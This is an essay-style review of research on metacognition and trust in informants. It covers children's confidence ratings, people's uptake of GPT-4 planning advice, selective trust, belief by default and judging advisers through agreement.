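Children's confidence ratings begin to track their accuracy later. *Child Witness Expressions of Certainty Are Informative* replots data from Hembacher and Ghetti, who asked children which of two drawings they had seen before and how sure they were. Three-year-olds were right about 84% of the time whether their confidence was low or high. Five-year-olds were right 69% of the time when unsure and about 93% of the time when sure. If infants' requests reflect uncertainty, people can act on doubt years before they can report it accurately, and confidence ratings may miss some of what prompts a request.

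### Asking an AI for help with a plan

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) tested whether confidence also influences whether people ask conversational AI for advice. In their first study, 200 US adults planned a team-building retreat, an office recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before planning each event, they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI on a seven-point scale. They could then write a plan alone or click a button for advice from GPT-4. The most complete plan for each event won $10.

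Everyone who asked saw the same advice, which GPT-4 had produced in advance from a fixed prompt, so how well people worded their questions could not affect the advice they got. The researchers had secretly deleted one important step from each piece of advice, such as transport for the camping trip or invitations for the dinner party.

Participants requested advice on 81% of events, and 126 of the 200 requested it every time. In the statistical model, a one-standard-deviation increase in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of a request by about five, and the same increase in self-confidence divided them by about five. This matches the formula, in which the gain depends on the difference between the adviser's accuracy and one's own.

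The request rate was far higher than the 25% in the dots experiment. The tasks differ in many ways, but one obvious reason is that the AI's advice was free. When the cost is zero, asking makes sense whenever the AI is likely to add anything, and here it usually did. Plans made with advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans made without it. (GPT-4 did the scoring, which may have favoured plans that resembled its own.)

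People's use of the advice was less impressive. Of the plans made with advice, 53% were over 80% similar to it in wording, and confidence had only a slight effect on how closely people followed it. Only 15% of plans made with advice included the deleted step, compared with 30% of plans by people who had declined advice. Neither kind of confidence predicted who would include the step. Colombatto and colleagues take this as a sign that people didn't check the advice properly. That is plausible, but people without advice had to think of every step themselves, and a long, tidy list may discourage people from thinking of more.

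People who decline advice may also be better planners, so the first study can't show that advice caused the omissions. The second study therefore randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or no advice on the middle two of four events. This time, the researchers deleted three steps from each piece of advice. People with advice included 18% of the deleted steps in their plans, and people without it included 25%. This gap is smaller than in the first study, but it is better evidence that the advice itself made people overlook steps. Plans made with advice were still more complete overall, at 56% compared with 44%.

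The assigned advice raised people's confidence in the AI's information by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it also raised self-confidence, but the evidence for this is weaker, because on average people were equally confident in themselves after planning with and without advice. Self-confidence before the task predicted self-confidence afterward less strongly with advice (a slope of 0.68) than without it (0.79), so people who began unsure ended up slightly surer than they would have been without advice, and people who began sure ended up slightly less so. Advice on the middle events had no detectable effect on either kind of confidence before the last event, which everyone planned alone.

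The two studies gave different results on whether advice makes self-confidence less informative. Colombatto and colleagues call this calibration, but they measured how closely self-confidence was related to the completeness of people's plans, which is nearer to sensitivity. In the first study, more confident people wrote slightly less complete plans when they took advice. The researchers describe those who declined advice as well calibrated, but the relationship in that group was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the second study, more confident people wrote slightly more complete plans, and assigning advice did not detectably change this relationship. The negative relationship among advice-takers in the first study may therefore come from who chooses to ask, or it may be due to chance. With only four events per person, neither study could measure an individual's metacognitive ability.

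Microsoft, which sells AI tools, funded the work and employs two of the three researchers. The results aren't especially flattering to AI, so this probably isn't a serious concern. A bigger limitation is that event planning has no clear right answers, and the participants had little at stake.

### Whether more accurate confidence leads to better asking

It is fairly well established that people ask when they feel unsure, but that doesn't mean people with more accurate confidence ask at better moments. Someone who always asks when unsure could still waste requests on questions they would have gotten right, if their confidence had little to do with whether they were right.

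In the dots experiment, people with higher metacognitive sensitivity were more consistent in asking when they felt unsure. Pescetelli and colleagues calculated each participant's metacognitive sensitivity as an area under the curve. They used the same method to calculate how well confidence separated the questions people asked about from those they didn't, with 0.5 again meaning no relationship. The score for asking ranged from 0.41 to 0.97, so some people's requests followed their confidence almost perfectly and others' didn't follow it at all. The two scores correlated at 0.67, even when they came from different blocks of the experiment.

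With 24 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. Differences in accuracy are unlikely to explain it, because the experimenters adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone's accuracy similar. Carelessness might explain it, because someone who moves the confidence slider without much thought will give ratings that predict neither their mistakes nor their requests, even if they have an excellent private sense of when they are likely to be wrong.

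More importantly, consistency doesn't mean that participants benefited. Those who asked more often had more accurate final answers (a correlation of 0.76), but the adviser was designed to be more accurate than they were, and accuracy doesn't account for the points they spent. A more useful comparison would be whether people with higher sensitivity earned more from their requests, net of the points spent on them, but Pescetelli and colleagues don't report this.

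In *Joint contributions of metacognition and self-beliefs to uncertainty-guided checking behavior* (Baptista, Maheu and colleagues, 2021), 28 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and could replay the display as often as they liked before answering. People replayed difficult displays more, and this tendency was stronger in those with a higher M-ratio, a measure of metacognition. A separate test, in which people picked whichever of two judgments they thought more likely to be right, didn't predict checking. Yet answers after checking were less accurate than immediate answers to equally difficult displays.

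Checking may not have caused the errors, since people probably replayed a display when they had been distracted or had seen it poorly, and those answers would have been worse anyway. Baptista and colleagues suggest two other explanations: each replay showed the dots in new positions, which may have confused people, or repeated checking may itself interfere with judgment. Whichever explanation is right, good monitoring can't help people much if it leads them to a useless source. A replay also isn't an informant, and a competent pharmacist would presumably have helped more.

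To settle this, a study would have to measure metacognitive sensitivity on one set of questions and the net gain from asking on another, with advisers of known quality and several prices for advice. The dots task could easily be adapted for this. But Rahnev found that metacognitive scores vary a lot from day to day, so the study would need hundreds of people rather than two dozen.

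## How people judge what an informant knows

Whether a question is worth asking depends partly on the informant's accuracy. Experimenters can tell participants how accurate an informant is, but in daily life people have to work it out from what they know about the informant and from the answer itself.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have mental mechanisms that protect them against misinformation, some of which assess the source. A reliable informant has to be competent, which means having genuine information, and benevolent, which means intending to share it. Competence and benevolence both depend on the situation. In one of their examples, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but not when she has one to sell. Epistemic vigilance is broader than epistemic monitoring because it covers an informant's motives as well as their knowledge.

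Other mechanisms screen the content of a statement. To understand it, a listener calls to mind a few related beliefs, and Sperber and colleagues argue that this exposes contradictions with little extra effort. If a drunk in the street reports a white elephant around the corner, the listener can dismiss it. If a man who looks about 22 says he is 29, the listener will probably believe him, because he should know his own age and the listener was only guessing. But when a trusted friend contradicts a firm belief, the listener has to lose some confidence in either the friend or the belief. To choose well, the listener needs an accurate sense of how much they and the friend each know.

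The main argument for these mechanisms is evolutionary. Speakers sometimes gain by deceiving people, so listeners who believed everything would eventually do better not to listen at all. This is a good reason to expect some vigilance, but it doesn't show that people are good at it. Sperber and colleagues review evidence that even trained people struggle to detect lies from a speaker's behaviour. They also describe an experiment by Willis and Todorov in which participants judged strangers' faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second. These ratings correlated with ratings made without a time limit at 0.73 for trustworthiness and 0.52 for competence. People form these impressions quickly, but the correlations don't show whether the impressions are accurate.

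### Whether people believe statements by default

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues proposed that people automatically believe a statement as they understand it and can reject it only afterwards, with effort. Psychologists call this the Spinozan model, after the philosopher Spinoza. In the rival Cartesian model, people can understand a statement without yet believing or disbelieving it.

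Gilbert's participants read supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. On some trials, the experimenters distracted them while they were processing that word, and participants later tended to remember the false statements from those trials as true. The Spinozan model predicts this error because it holds that people believe a statement first and correct it afterwards, so interrupting the correction leaves the belief in place.

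Mandelbaum (2014) argues that people generally believe what others say even when they know it is false. According to *Belief*, people often believe things without checking the source or whether the claim fits with what they already think. If that is right, vigilance can only correct false beliefs after people have formed them.

Sperber and colleagues reply that Gilbert's participants had no reason to care, since nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran similar experiments with statements whose falsity would matter more, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. Sperber and colleagues also object that people who became critical only when the situation called for it would have to notice such situations, which already requires vigilance. They compare listening to walking through a crowd, where people trust each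 other not to collide but still pay some attention to where others are going.

Guessing may explain part of Gilbert's result. People who have forgotten whether a statement was true have to guess, and if they usually guess "true", they will look as if they believed it all along. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. They showed 208 people 60 claims about invented brands, most with a badge marking the claim as true or false. If people store a note only when something is false, as the Spinozan model holds, they should remember "false" badges better. In the group that saw mostly true claims, participants who recognised a claim remembered a "true" badge with an estimated probability of 0.62 and a "false" badge with 0.66. In the group that saw mostly false claims, the figures were 0.61 and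 0.57. Neither difference was statistically significant. This counts against the Spinozan model, although the study didn't directly test what happens when people are distracted.

The guesses seem to depend on how plausible a statement is. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated Gilbert's experiment with claims about the real world. When statements were plausible, people mistook false ones for true more often than the reverse, but this pattern switched for implausible statements. Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, found much the same with 328 people. When participants had forgotten a verdict, they guessed according to plausibility, but they remembered surprising verdicts better, such as that it is possible to marry a dead person in France.

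People don't seem to believe everything they understand, though the question isn't fully settled. *Processing of veracity cues* (2025) used connected accounts of events and again found that people mistook false information for true more often than the reverse. People are probably somewhat inclined to accept plausible statements, especially when little depends on them. The bigger weakness of screening content is that a wrong answer can be plausible, particularly to someone who knows little about the subject, so people also need ways to judge the source.

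### Access to the facts

One reason to believe someone is that they have seen something you haven't. Robinson and Whitcombe (2003), whose work Sperber and colleagues cite, tested whether children aged three to five consider this. After a child formed a view about what an object was, an adult contradicted it, sometimes with better information than the child had and sometimes with worse.

The children were good at changing their minds when the adult was better informed and keeping their original belief otherwise. They were less accurate when they had to recall what information each person had, and worst at reporting whether their final belief came from their own experience or from what the adult told them. Children's requests for help show a similar gap between acting on doubt and reporting it.

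Access is less useful for judging expertise. The pharmacist and the friend can both look at the same packet of ibuprofen, but only the pharmacist may understand what it means for someone with high blood pressure. People can look for this difference in how often each informant has been right before.

### Past accuracy and selective trust

In the standard experiment on selective trust, which Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) described in *Trust in Testimony*, a child watches two adults name familiar objects. One always gets the names right and the other always gets them wrong, for example by calling a ball a shoe. The adults then give different names, "mido" and "toma", to an object the child has never seen, and the child has to say which it is. Because the child already knows what the familiar objects are called, he or she can tell which adult named them accurately.

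Koenig, Clément and Harris found that three- and four-year-olds could tell which adult had been accurate. Children who consistently identified the accurate or inaccurate adult then preferred the new words that the accurate adult used. Children generally show this preference by age four, according to *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity in children’s novel word learning* (2026).

Nearly every useful informant makes some mistakes, so calibrating trust requires comparing how often informants are wrong. Pasquini and colleagues (2007) tested whether young children can do this by varying how often each adult made mistakes. Three-year-olds preferred the more accurate adult only if that adult had made no mistakes. Four-year-olds also preferred an adult who had been right 75% of the time to one who had been right 25% of the time.

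Simpler forms of selective trust appear earlier. *The development of social learning* (Ishikawa and Itakura, 2024) describes an experiment in which eight-month-olds saw faces look toward a place where an animal might appear. One face was always right, and another was right only one time in four. The infants looked longer at the places the reliable face had indicated. At 14 to 16 months, infants were less likely to follow the gaze of an adult who had acted delighted by an empty container. *24-Month-Olds’ Selective Learning Is Not an All-or-None Phenomenon* (2015) found that two-year-olds learned an oddly presented new word from someone who had named familiar objects correctly. Ishikawa and Itakura also cite a meta-analysis of 63 papers with 6,525 participants, which found selective word learning between ages two and five, though it varied with age and task.

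These results may not mean that children think about what the speaker knows. Children might just pay more attention to an adult whose words match what they see, and so learn that adult's new words better. Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, tested this by introducing the new word first. Forty-two five-year-olds heard two women apply the word "mido" to different objects, and only afterwards found out which woman named familiar objects correctly. Even so, 69% chose the object that the accurate woman had called a mido, and 74% did when they chose again with neither woman in view. Of the 29 children who chose correctly the first time, 16 explained their choice by mentioning the women's reliability.

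Greater attention while learning the word can't explain this, because no informant had seemed more reliable at that point. Many children can therefore reason about an informant's competence by age five, if not earlier. The experiment can't show whether infants who look longer at certain places are doing anything similar.

Young children may keep believing what someone tells them even after that person has misled them. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, an experimenter misled three-year-olds about where she had hidden a sticker. If she put an arrow in the wrong place, they soon learned to search in the other place, but if she told them the wrong place, they kept believing her. Children may also trust people more for sounding informative. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* (2026), children preferred to learn from people who had made informative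 claims rather than from people who had stated obvious tautologies, even though they couldn't tell whether the informative claims were true. By age five, they did so on every measure. This preference is reasonable, since someone who only says that a dog is a dog has shown no knowledge, but it could also lead children to trust someone who makes up interesting facts.

### Confidence and when it backfires

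People often don't know how reliable an informant has been in the past. The woman with high blood pressure may never have met this pharmacist, but she can hear how sure he sounds. Treating a speaker's confidence as a sign that they are right is called the confidence heuristic. Sperber and colleagues cite evidence that even three-year-olds notice that people can assert things more or less strongly.

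The heuristic is reasonable if informants have good metacognitive sensitivity. The pharmacist knows whether he is remembering a clear guideline or partly guessing, and listeners can hear the difference in his tone. But some people sound sure about everything, and salesmen have a reason to, so listeners need some protection against unfounded confidence.

Vullioud and colleagues (2017) argue that confidence persuades listeners because it is a commitment, since speakers who sound sure stake their reputation on being right. In their experiments, two people gave the same advice, one confidently and one hesitantly. Participants were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but after learning that the advice was wrong, they trusted the hesitant adviser more.

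Advisers can be expected to lose trust after a mistake, so Vullioud and colleagues also compared confidence with competence. Some participants chose between advisers who differed in confidence, and others between advisers who differed in competence. When the advice proved wrong, the confident adviser lost more trust than the competent one. This supports the commitment account, because listeners seem to punish speakers specifically for persuading them through confidence.

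Tenney and colleagues (2007) asked whether people also consider how well a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy. In a mock trial, participants read testimony that turned out to contain a mistake. The mistake reduced a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about that detail than when they had been unsure of it, and the less confident witness could end up seeming more credible. Someone who doubts the right details shows that their confidence is a useful guide to their accuracy. Tenney and colleagues call this calibration, although it is closer to metacognitive sensitivity.

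Judging whether an informant's confidence matches their accuracy seems to take effort. Tenney and colleagues (2011) found that both adults and children aged five and six used accuracy and confidence to judge informants, but only adults rated informants lower when the two didn't match. Even adults had trouble using the match when they had to do a second task at the same time.

Confidence therefore backfires mainly when listeners discover a mistake and can spare the attention to connect it with how sure the speaker was. If the pharmacist is wrong but the woman comes to no obvious harm, she will probably never find out, and his confidence won't hurt his credibility. Listeners can also overreact to a single mistake, since even a perfectly calibrated informant who says they are 90% sure will be wrong one time in ten. To tell bad luck from overconfidence, people need to see many answers, and most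 informants don't give them that many.

### Influence from sources that people know are unreliable

Even when people know how reliable a source is, they may not use that knowledge well. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices* (Ota, Ciston and colleagues, 2026), 140 people took part in five online experiments. On each trial they saw six squares, each from a different source, and decided whether the correct colour was red or blue. A percentage above each square gave the probability that its source was showing the correct colour.

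The best strategy is to give each source a weight based on its probability of being right, r:

weight = ln(r / (1 − r))

A person should add up the weights for each colour and choose the colour with the larger total. A 65% source has a weight of 0.62 and a 55% source has a weight of 0.20, so one 65% source narrowly outweighs three 55% sources. A 50% source has a weight of zero. A 35% source has a weight of −0.62, which makes it as useful as a 65% source to anyone who reverses its answer.

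Participants leaned toward the colour shown by 50% sources, even though the experimenters had explained that these sources were no better than a coin flip. In the two experiments that used only 50%, 55% and 65% sources, a 50% source influenced people's choices about half as much as a 55% source. In a model of the choices, people treated 50% sources as if they were right an estimated 54% to 62% of the time across the five experiments. The exact figures depend on how the model handles randomness in people's choices, but the bias is in the same direction regardless.

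People also struggled to use sources that were usually wrong. Those whose sources were 35%, 45% and 50% accurate chose the correct colour 58% of the time, compared with 64% for those whose sources were 50%, 55% and 65% accurate, even though both sets were equally informative.

In two of the experiments, participants also rated how much a particular kind of source had influenced each choice. They reported more influence from the 50% sources when more of those squares matched their choice. Ota and colleagues conclude that people were aware of the bias. They may well have been, but they could also have given these ratings by remembering how many squares matched, without any insight into how they had decided. Participants whom the 50% sources had influenced more also reported more influence, but only in one of the two experiments.

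The bias may not have reduced people's accuracy much. Those who gave 50% sources more credit were detectably less accurate in only one of the five experiments. Ota and colleagues suggest that some participants may have used the worthless squares only to break ties, which would be harmless. Others may have assumed that nobody would show them worthless information, which is usually a useful assumption in conversation.

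Other people's reactions can also affect confidence after someone has already answered. In *Source unreliability decreases but does not cancel the impact of social information* (Jacquot, Eskenazi and colleagues, 2015), 28 people judged whether displays contained more or fewer dots than a reference display. After each answer, they saw a video of someone nodding, shaking their head or shrugging, supposedly because that person had given the same answer, the opposite answer or no answer. Participants then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The experimenters had introduced one person in the videos as 94% to 99% accurate and another as 61% to 66% accurate, but the reactions in the main trials were random.

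Overall, a nod left participants about eight points more confident than a shake of the head, and about six points more confident than a shrug. Nods from the less competent person raised confidence too, but by less. Afterwards, 52% of the 25 participants in the analysis said that this person had influenced them, compared with 88% for the competent person.

Jacquot and colleagues call this tendency apparently irrational, but some influence was reasonable. A person who is right 63% of the time on a task with two options does better than chance. If a participant is 70% sure of an answer and such a person independently agrees, the participant's confidence should rise to 80%. But participants had also seen easy practice trials in which the less competent person's reactions were wrong twice as often as they were right. This mixed evidence makes it hard to say how much a nod should have influenced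 them.

Participants' response to disagreement is harder to justify. By the same calculation, a head shake should have lowered their confidence from 70% to 58%, but they reacted to it no more than to a shrug. Jacquot and colleagues suggest that people may accept agreement readily because it helps them think well of themselves. If so, an informant who often agrees could make people more confident without making them more accurate.

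### A general disposition to trust

All these cues concern a particular informant, but people also differ in trust propensity, their general willingness to trust others. Questionnaires measure it with statements such as "My tendency to trust others is high." One might expect people who agree with such statements to believe more of what they hear.

Bertram, Lalot and colleagues (2025), in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments*, tested this in three preregistered studies with 679 people in total. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire first and judged statements in a later session. The first study used 37 statements that an earlier group had found hard to judge, such as "Drinking alcohol decreases core body temperature." In the second, the same statements appeared in speech bubbles, supposedly from other participants, and people had to say whether each person was lying. In the third,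 they played jurors and judged ten witness statements.

Trust propensity didn't predict how often people believed the statements in any of the studies. The odds ratios were 0.98, 1.00 and 1.00, where 1 means no relationship. A belief that people in general are trustworthy didn't reliably predict it either, although the evidence for no effect was weaker. More trusting participants expected fewer people to lie to them, but that expectation didn't predict their judgments either.

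The design of the studies limited how much general trust could affect participants' judgments. Participants had nothing at stake and never met the people they were judging. In the last two studies, they could only call a statement truthful or a lie, so they couldn't say that the speaker was honestly mistaken. Bertram and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Levine and colleagues in which more trusting people did believe others more often, but were no better at telling truth from lies.

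Even if that finding is right, trust propensity is a poor substitute for epistemic monitoring, because someone who is generally a little more trusting will believe both the friend and the pharmacist a little more, even when the friend is wrong.

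## Why judging one's own knowledge might help in judging another's

People often don't find out whether an informant was right, so they can't count the informant's mistakes. They can still compare the informant's answers with their own, but what they can learn about the informant from a disagreement depends on how likely their own answer was to be right, which they have to estimate using metacognition.

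Self-knowledge could also help if people judge an informant by imagining how sure they would be in the informant's place. Or perhaps both judgments rely on a single mental ability, so that people who are good at one tend to be good at the other.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Suppose a person and an adviser answer the same yes-or-no questions and make independent mistakes. If the person is right with probability q and the adviser with probability a, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

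P(agree) = qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)

On questions with two possible answers, someone who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate adviser on 74% of questions and with a 60% accurate adviser on 56%. They can therefore tell which adviser is better without seeing the correct answers. On questions where they are 95% likely to be right, agreement rises to 86% and 59%, so the gap grows from 18 percentage points to 27. In general, the gap in agreement is the gap in the advisers' accuracy multiplied by 2q − 1, where q is the person's probability of being right. The gap is zero for someone who is guessing, because they agree with every adviser half the time.

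Even a perfect adviser agrees with an 80% accurate person only 80% of the time, so someone who treated the agreement rate as the adviser's accuracy could never discover that the adviser was better than they were. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people instead weight agreement by their own confidence. Someone who is 80% sure of an answer should treat an adviser's disagreement as a 20% chance that the adviser was right, rather than as a definite mistake. Disagreements that occur mainly when the person is unsure therefore only slightly lower their estimate of the adviser's accuracy.

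This works only if people's confidence is accurate. Someone who feels 95% sure of their answers but gets only 60% of them right will agree with the 90% accurate adviser on 58% of the questions, about what they would expect from the 60% accurate adviser. They will take the better adviser for a poor informant because that adviser keeps correcting their mistakes.

Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people can learn about advisers without feedback. In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, heard one of four virtual advisers, and then revised their answer and confidence. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. One adviser in each pair had good metacognitive sensitivity and was always right when she said she was sure. The other said she was sure just as often, but her confidence was unrelated to whether she was right.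 Half the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

Even without feedback, participants changed their confidence more in response to advisers who were more accurate or whose confidence was informative. This is fairly impressive because participants were right only about 71% of the time, so a 20-point difference in advisers' accuracy produces only an eight-point difference in how often they agree with participants. Participants' ratings of the advisers followed the same pattern, but the differences weren't statistically significant in the group without feedback, which had only 23 people.

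Participants would have reached much the same conclusions just by counting agreements, so the experiment doesn't show that they used their confidence. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers had to break the link between agreement and accuracy.

### When people share an adviser's mistakes

That link doesn't hold when people share mistakes. A friend who has read the same inaccurate web page as the woman with high blood pressure will agree with her about ibuprofen, and she may conclude that he knows a lot about medicines.

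In a second experiment, also with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung programmed advisers to agree with participants on about 80% or 60% of questions and, independently, to be right about 80% or 60% of the time. One adviser agreed often but was inaccurate because she tended to repeat participants' mistakes. Another was accurate but agreed less often because she usually disagreed when participants were wrong.

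The design lets us calculate how informative each adviser's opinion was. Participants were expected to be right 70% of the time. When the accurate, less agreeable adviser agreed with them, their chance of being right rose to 92%, and when she disagreed, it fell to 38%. When the inaccurate, agreeable adviser agreed with them, their chance of being right fell slightly, to 69%, and when she disagreed, it rose to 75%.

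Participants without feedback nevertheless gave higher ratings to advisers who agreed with them more, and the advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on those ratings. Accuracy had a small, borderline significant effect on how far the advice moved their confidence. Participants with feedback paid much more attention to accuracy, but among equally accurate advisers they still preferred those who agreed with them more.

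The third experiment directly tested whether people weight agreement by their own confidence. Its three advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall, so someone who only counted agreements couldn't have told them apart. When a participant's first answer was right, one adviser agreed 80% of the time if the participant was confident and 60% if the participant was unsure. Another did the reverse, and the third agreed 70% of the time regardless of confidence.

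Among the 23 people without feedback, the adviser who supported their confident answers earned higher ratings and had more influence than the one who agreed at a constant rate, as the confidence account predicts. But her advantage over the adviser who did the reverse wasn't significant, even with a one-tailed test. The constant adviser also came last, whereas the researchers' model predicted that the reverse adviser would. Participants with feedback gave their lowest ratings to the adviser who supported their confident answers, which makes sense because she mostly agreed with them when they least needed reassurance.

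People probably use their own confidence to judge advisers, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they use agreement. In computer simulations by Pescetelli and Yeung, either habit could divide a population. When feedback was rare and the simulated people had only weak evidence to go on, those who began with the same bias came to trust one another more than outsiders, even though both groups were equally accurate.

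### Choosing whom to hear from

People can also avoid informants who disagree with them. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) ran nine online experiments and analysed data from 360 people. Participants got to know two advisers, then chose which one to hear from on each question. Some judged dots, and others answered questions about when historical events happened.

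Without feedback, participants who judged dots chose the more accurate adviser 57% of the time in one experiment and the more agreeable adviser 61% of the time in another. On the history questions, participants chose the more agreeable adviser 63% of the time but showed no significant preference for the more accurate one.

The formula can explain why participants failed to find the accurate historian. They got only 59% of the history questions right, so a 21-point difference in the advisers' accuracy produced only about a four-point difference in how often the advisers agreed with them. They heard each adviser answer 15 questions before choosing, so the better adviser would have agreed with them on only about half a question more than the other. People who know little about a subject need to hear many answers from informants before they can use agreement to judge who is more accurate.

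Jaquiery and Yeung had participants choose between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one. Without feedback, participants chose the agreeable adviser 46% of the time in the dots task and 51% in the history task, though the researchers had expected them to favor her. Individuals ranged from always choosing her to never doing so. With feedback, participants chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time.

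This result fits poorly with the idea that people simply use agreement in place of accuracy. Jaquiery and Yeung suggest that some participants may have become suspicious of an adviser who agreed with them even when they were almost guessing. If so, participants whose confidence was a better guide to their accuracy should have been better at recognizing such an adviser. The researchers don't report a test of this, but their data might allow one.

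### Imagining oneself in the informant's place

According to simulation theory, people work out what others think by imagining themselves in the same position. To judge whether a friend is likely to know something, a person would ask how sure they would be themselves, and then assume the friend is equally sure.

Some findings fit the idea that people use their sense of their own knowledge to judge what others know. In *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?*, Baer, Malik and Odic (2021) cite evidence that people predict other people's learning more accurately if they have first predicted their own. They also describe a study in which adults who had learned and then forgotten some trivia were more likely to think that their peers knew it, perhaps because the questions felt familiar.

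If people judge others by simulating them, those with better metacognition should be better at recognising accurate informants, at least when everyone is doing the same task. Baer and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 374 children, mostly aged four to seven. To measure metacognition, they showed children two questions about which of two shapes was larger, and let them choose which question to answer. A child who can compare their own levels of confidence should usually choose the easier question. (In one experiment, children answered both questions and then chose the answer they were surer of.)

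To measure how well children judged others, the researchers held a pretend drawing contest in which two girls tried to copy a shape at its exact size. One girl's copies were about a fifth too large or too small, while the other's were at least twice or at most half the right size. After seeing three copies by each girl, children said who had won and which girl they would ask for help. They also chose between two new copies without seeing the original. Each child judged four pairs of girls.

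Even four-year-olds chose the easier question more often than chance, and children aged five and over tended to name the right winner. But the two skills were almost unrelated. With age held constant, metacognitive scores across all four experiments correlated at 0.06 with choosing the winner, 0.07 with choosing whom to ask, and 0.03 with choosing between the new copies. The data were roughly four to six times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was one.

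One experiment with 81 children found correlations of 0.29 for choosing the winner and 0.36 for choosing whom to ask. The researchers then tested 132 children, enough for a 90% chance of detecting the smaller correlation, but found neither correlation.

The tests were short, with only four pairs of girls and 15 to 20 confidence choices, which can make scores unreliable and hide correlations. However, scores for choosing the winner correlated with age at between 0.35 and 0.56, so they weren't just noise, and a strong link with metacognition should probably have shown up too. A more serious limitation is that children saw only photographs of the girls, so they could judge the girls' past accuracy but couldn't see anyone hesitate. Children who know what their own hesitation means might still be better at noticing it in other people.

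Children can use their own experience to judge what someone else could see. In *Children transition from simple associations to explicitly reasoned social learning strategies* (Blakey, Renner and colleagues, 2022), 109 children aged four to eight looked through two screens that seemed similar from a distance. One turned out to be opaque and the other partly see-through. The children then had to choose between two informants who had sat behind different screens while someone hid a reward.

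About half the children learned to choose the informant who could see. Some of them may only have learned which colour of screen went with the reward, so the researchers changed the set-up to make such rules misleading. Among the children who had succeeded before the change, three of the seven four-year-olds and all 12 eight-year-olds kept choosing the right informant on most trials. The older children may have imagined themselves behind the screens, or they may have reasoned that nobody can see through an opaque screen.

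Simulation also has a basic weakness for judging expertise, because it works best for informants who resemble oneself. The woman may find drug interactions confusing, but she would be wrong to conclude that the pharmacist does too. She needs to know that her uncertainty comes from her lack of training, and she can't learn that from simulation alone.

### Whether one ability serves both judgments

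Some philosophers and psychologists think self-knowledge and knowledge of others are closely linked. Peter Carruthers argues that people know their own minds by applying their theory of mind (the ability to infer what another agent believes, knows or wants) to themselves. Someone who notices that they took a long time to answer might conclude that they are unsure, just as they would about anyone else.

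Others think that metacognition has its own sources of information. Joëlle Proust emphasises signals from a person's own mental activity, such as how easily an answer comes to mind. These signals could guide behaviour even in a creature with no concept of knowledge. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich also argue that we know ourselves and others through separate mechanisms. If they are right, someone could judge their own answers well but other people's badly.

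One way to test these views is to see whether difficulties with theory of mind come with difficulties in metacognition. In experiments by Toby Nicholson and colleagues, published in 2021, autistic participants, who often find theory-of-mind tasks harder, were less accurate than non-autistic participants at judging their own knowledge explicitly. They did about as well on an implicit task of a kind also used with animals. When non-autistic adults did a theory-of-mind task at the same time, their explicit judgments became less accurate, but their performance on the implicit task didn't get worse.

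These results suggest that Carruthers may be right about explicit judgments and Proust about simpler responses to uncertainty. But they don't show that people know themselves by interpreting their own behaviour. Explicit judgments about oneself and about others both require thinking about what someone knows, so the two could compete for the same mental resources even if they start from different evidence.

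Studies of young children fit this division fairly well. In one study described by Baer and colleagues, three-year-olds who did better on theory-of-mind tests knew more about memory strategies at age five, for example that difficult items take longer to memorise. By contrast, Bernard and colleagues found no correlation between preschoolers' theory of mind and their ability to skip questions when unsure. A later study of German and Japanese children found the same.

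The link with memory strategies may be partly due to language, since a child who understands the word "know" has an advantage on both kinds of test. Baer and colleagues avoided such words as far as they could, which may be one reason they found no link.

Baer and colleagues also describe an exception, a study of 18-month-olds by Kuzyk and colleagues. Infants who kept trying at impossible tasks were also more likely to learn a new word from an unreliable speaker. This looks like a link between metacognition and selective trust long before children can talk about knowledge. Baer and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. Some infants may seek out as much information as they can, both by persisting and by listening to anyone who offers it. The results are consistent with both explanations.

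### Which ability develops first

If people know themselves by applying their theory of mind, children shouldn't be able to judge their own knowledge explicitly until they can judge other people's. For a long time, the evidence seemed to fit this prediction. Children recognise ignorance in others by about age three, but in some tests they don't recognise their own until about six.

In these tests, an experimenter shows a child two or more toys, secretly hides one of them in a box, and asks whether the child knows what is inside. Young children often say that they do, but they correctly say they don't know when they have seen none of the toys. They seem to find it hard to recognise that knowing which toys could be in the box isn't the same as knowing which one is.

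As with asking for help, children's decisions about informing others can reflect what they know more accurately than their answers to direct questions do. In *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016) let 36 three- and four-year-olds choose whether to tell an adult what was in a box or let the experimenter tell him. The children agreed to tell him on 63% of trials when they knew which toy it was, 47% when it could be either of two toys, and 33% when they had seen no toys. Yet when the experimenter later asked the same children whether they knew what was in the box, they often claimed to know in the two-toy condition.

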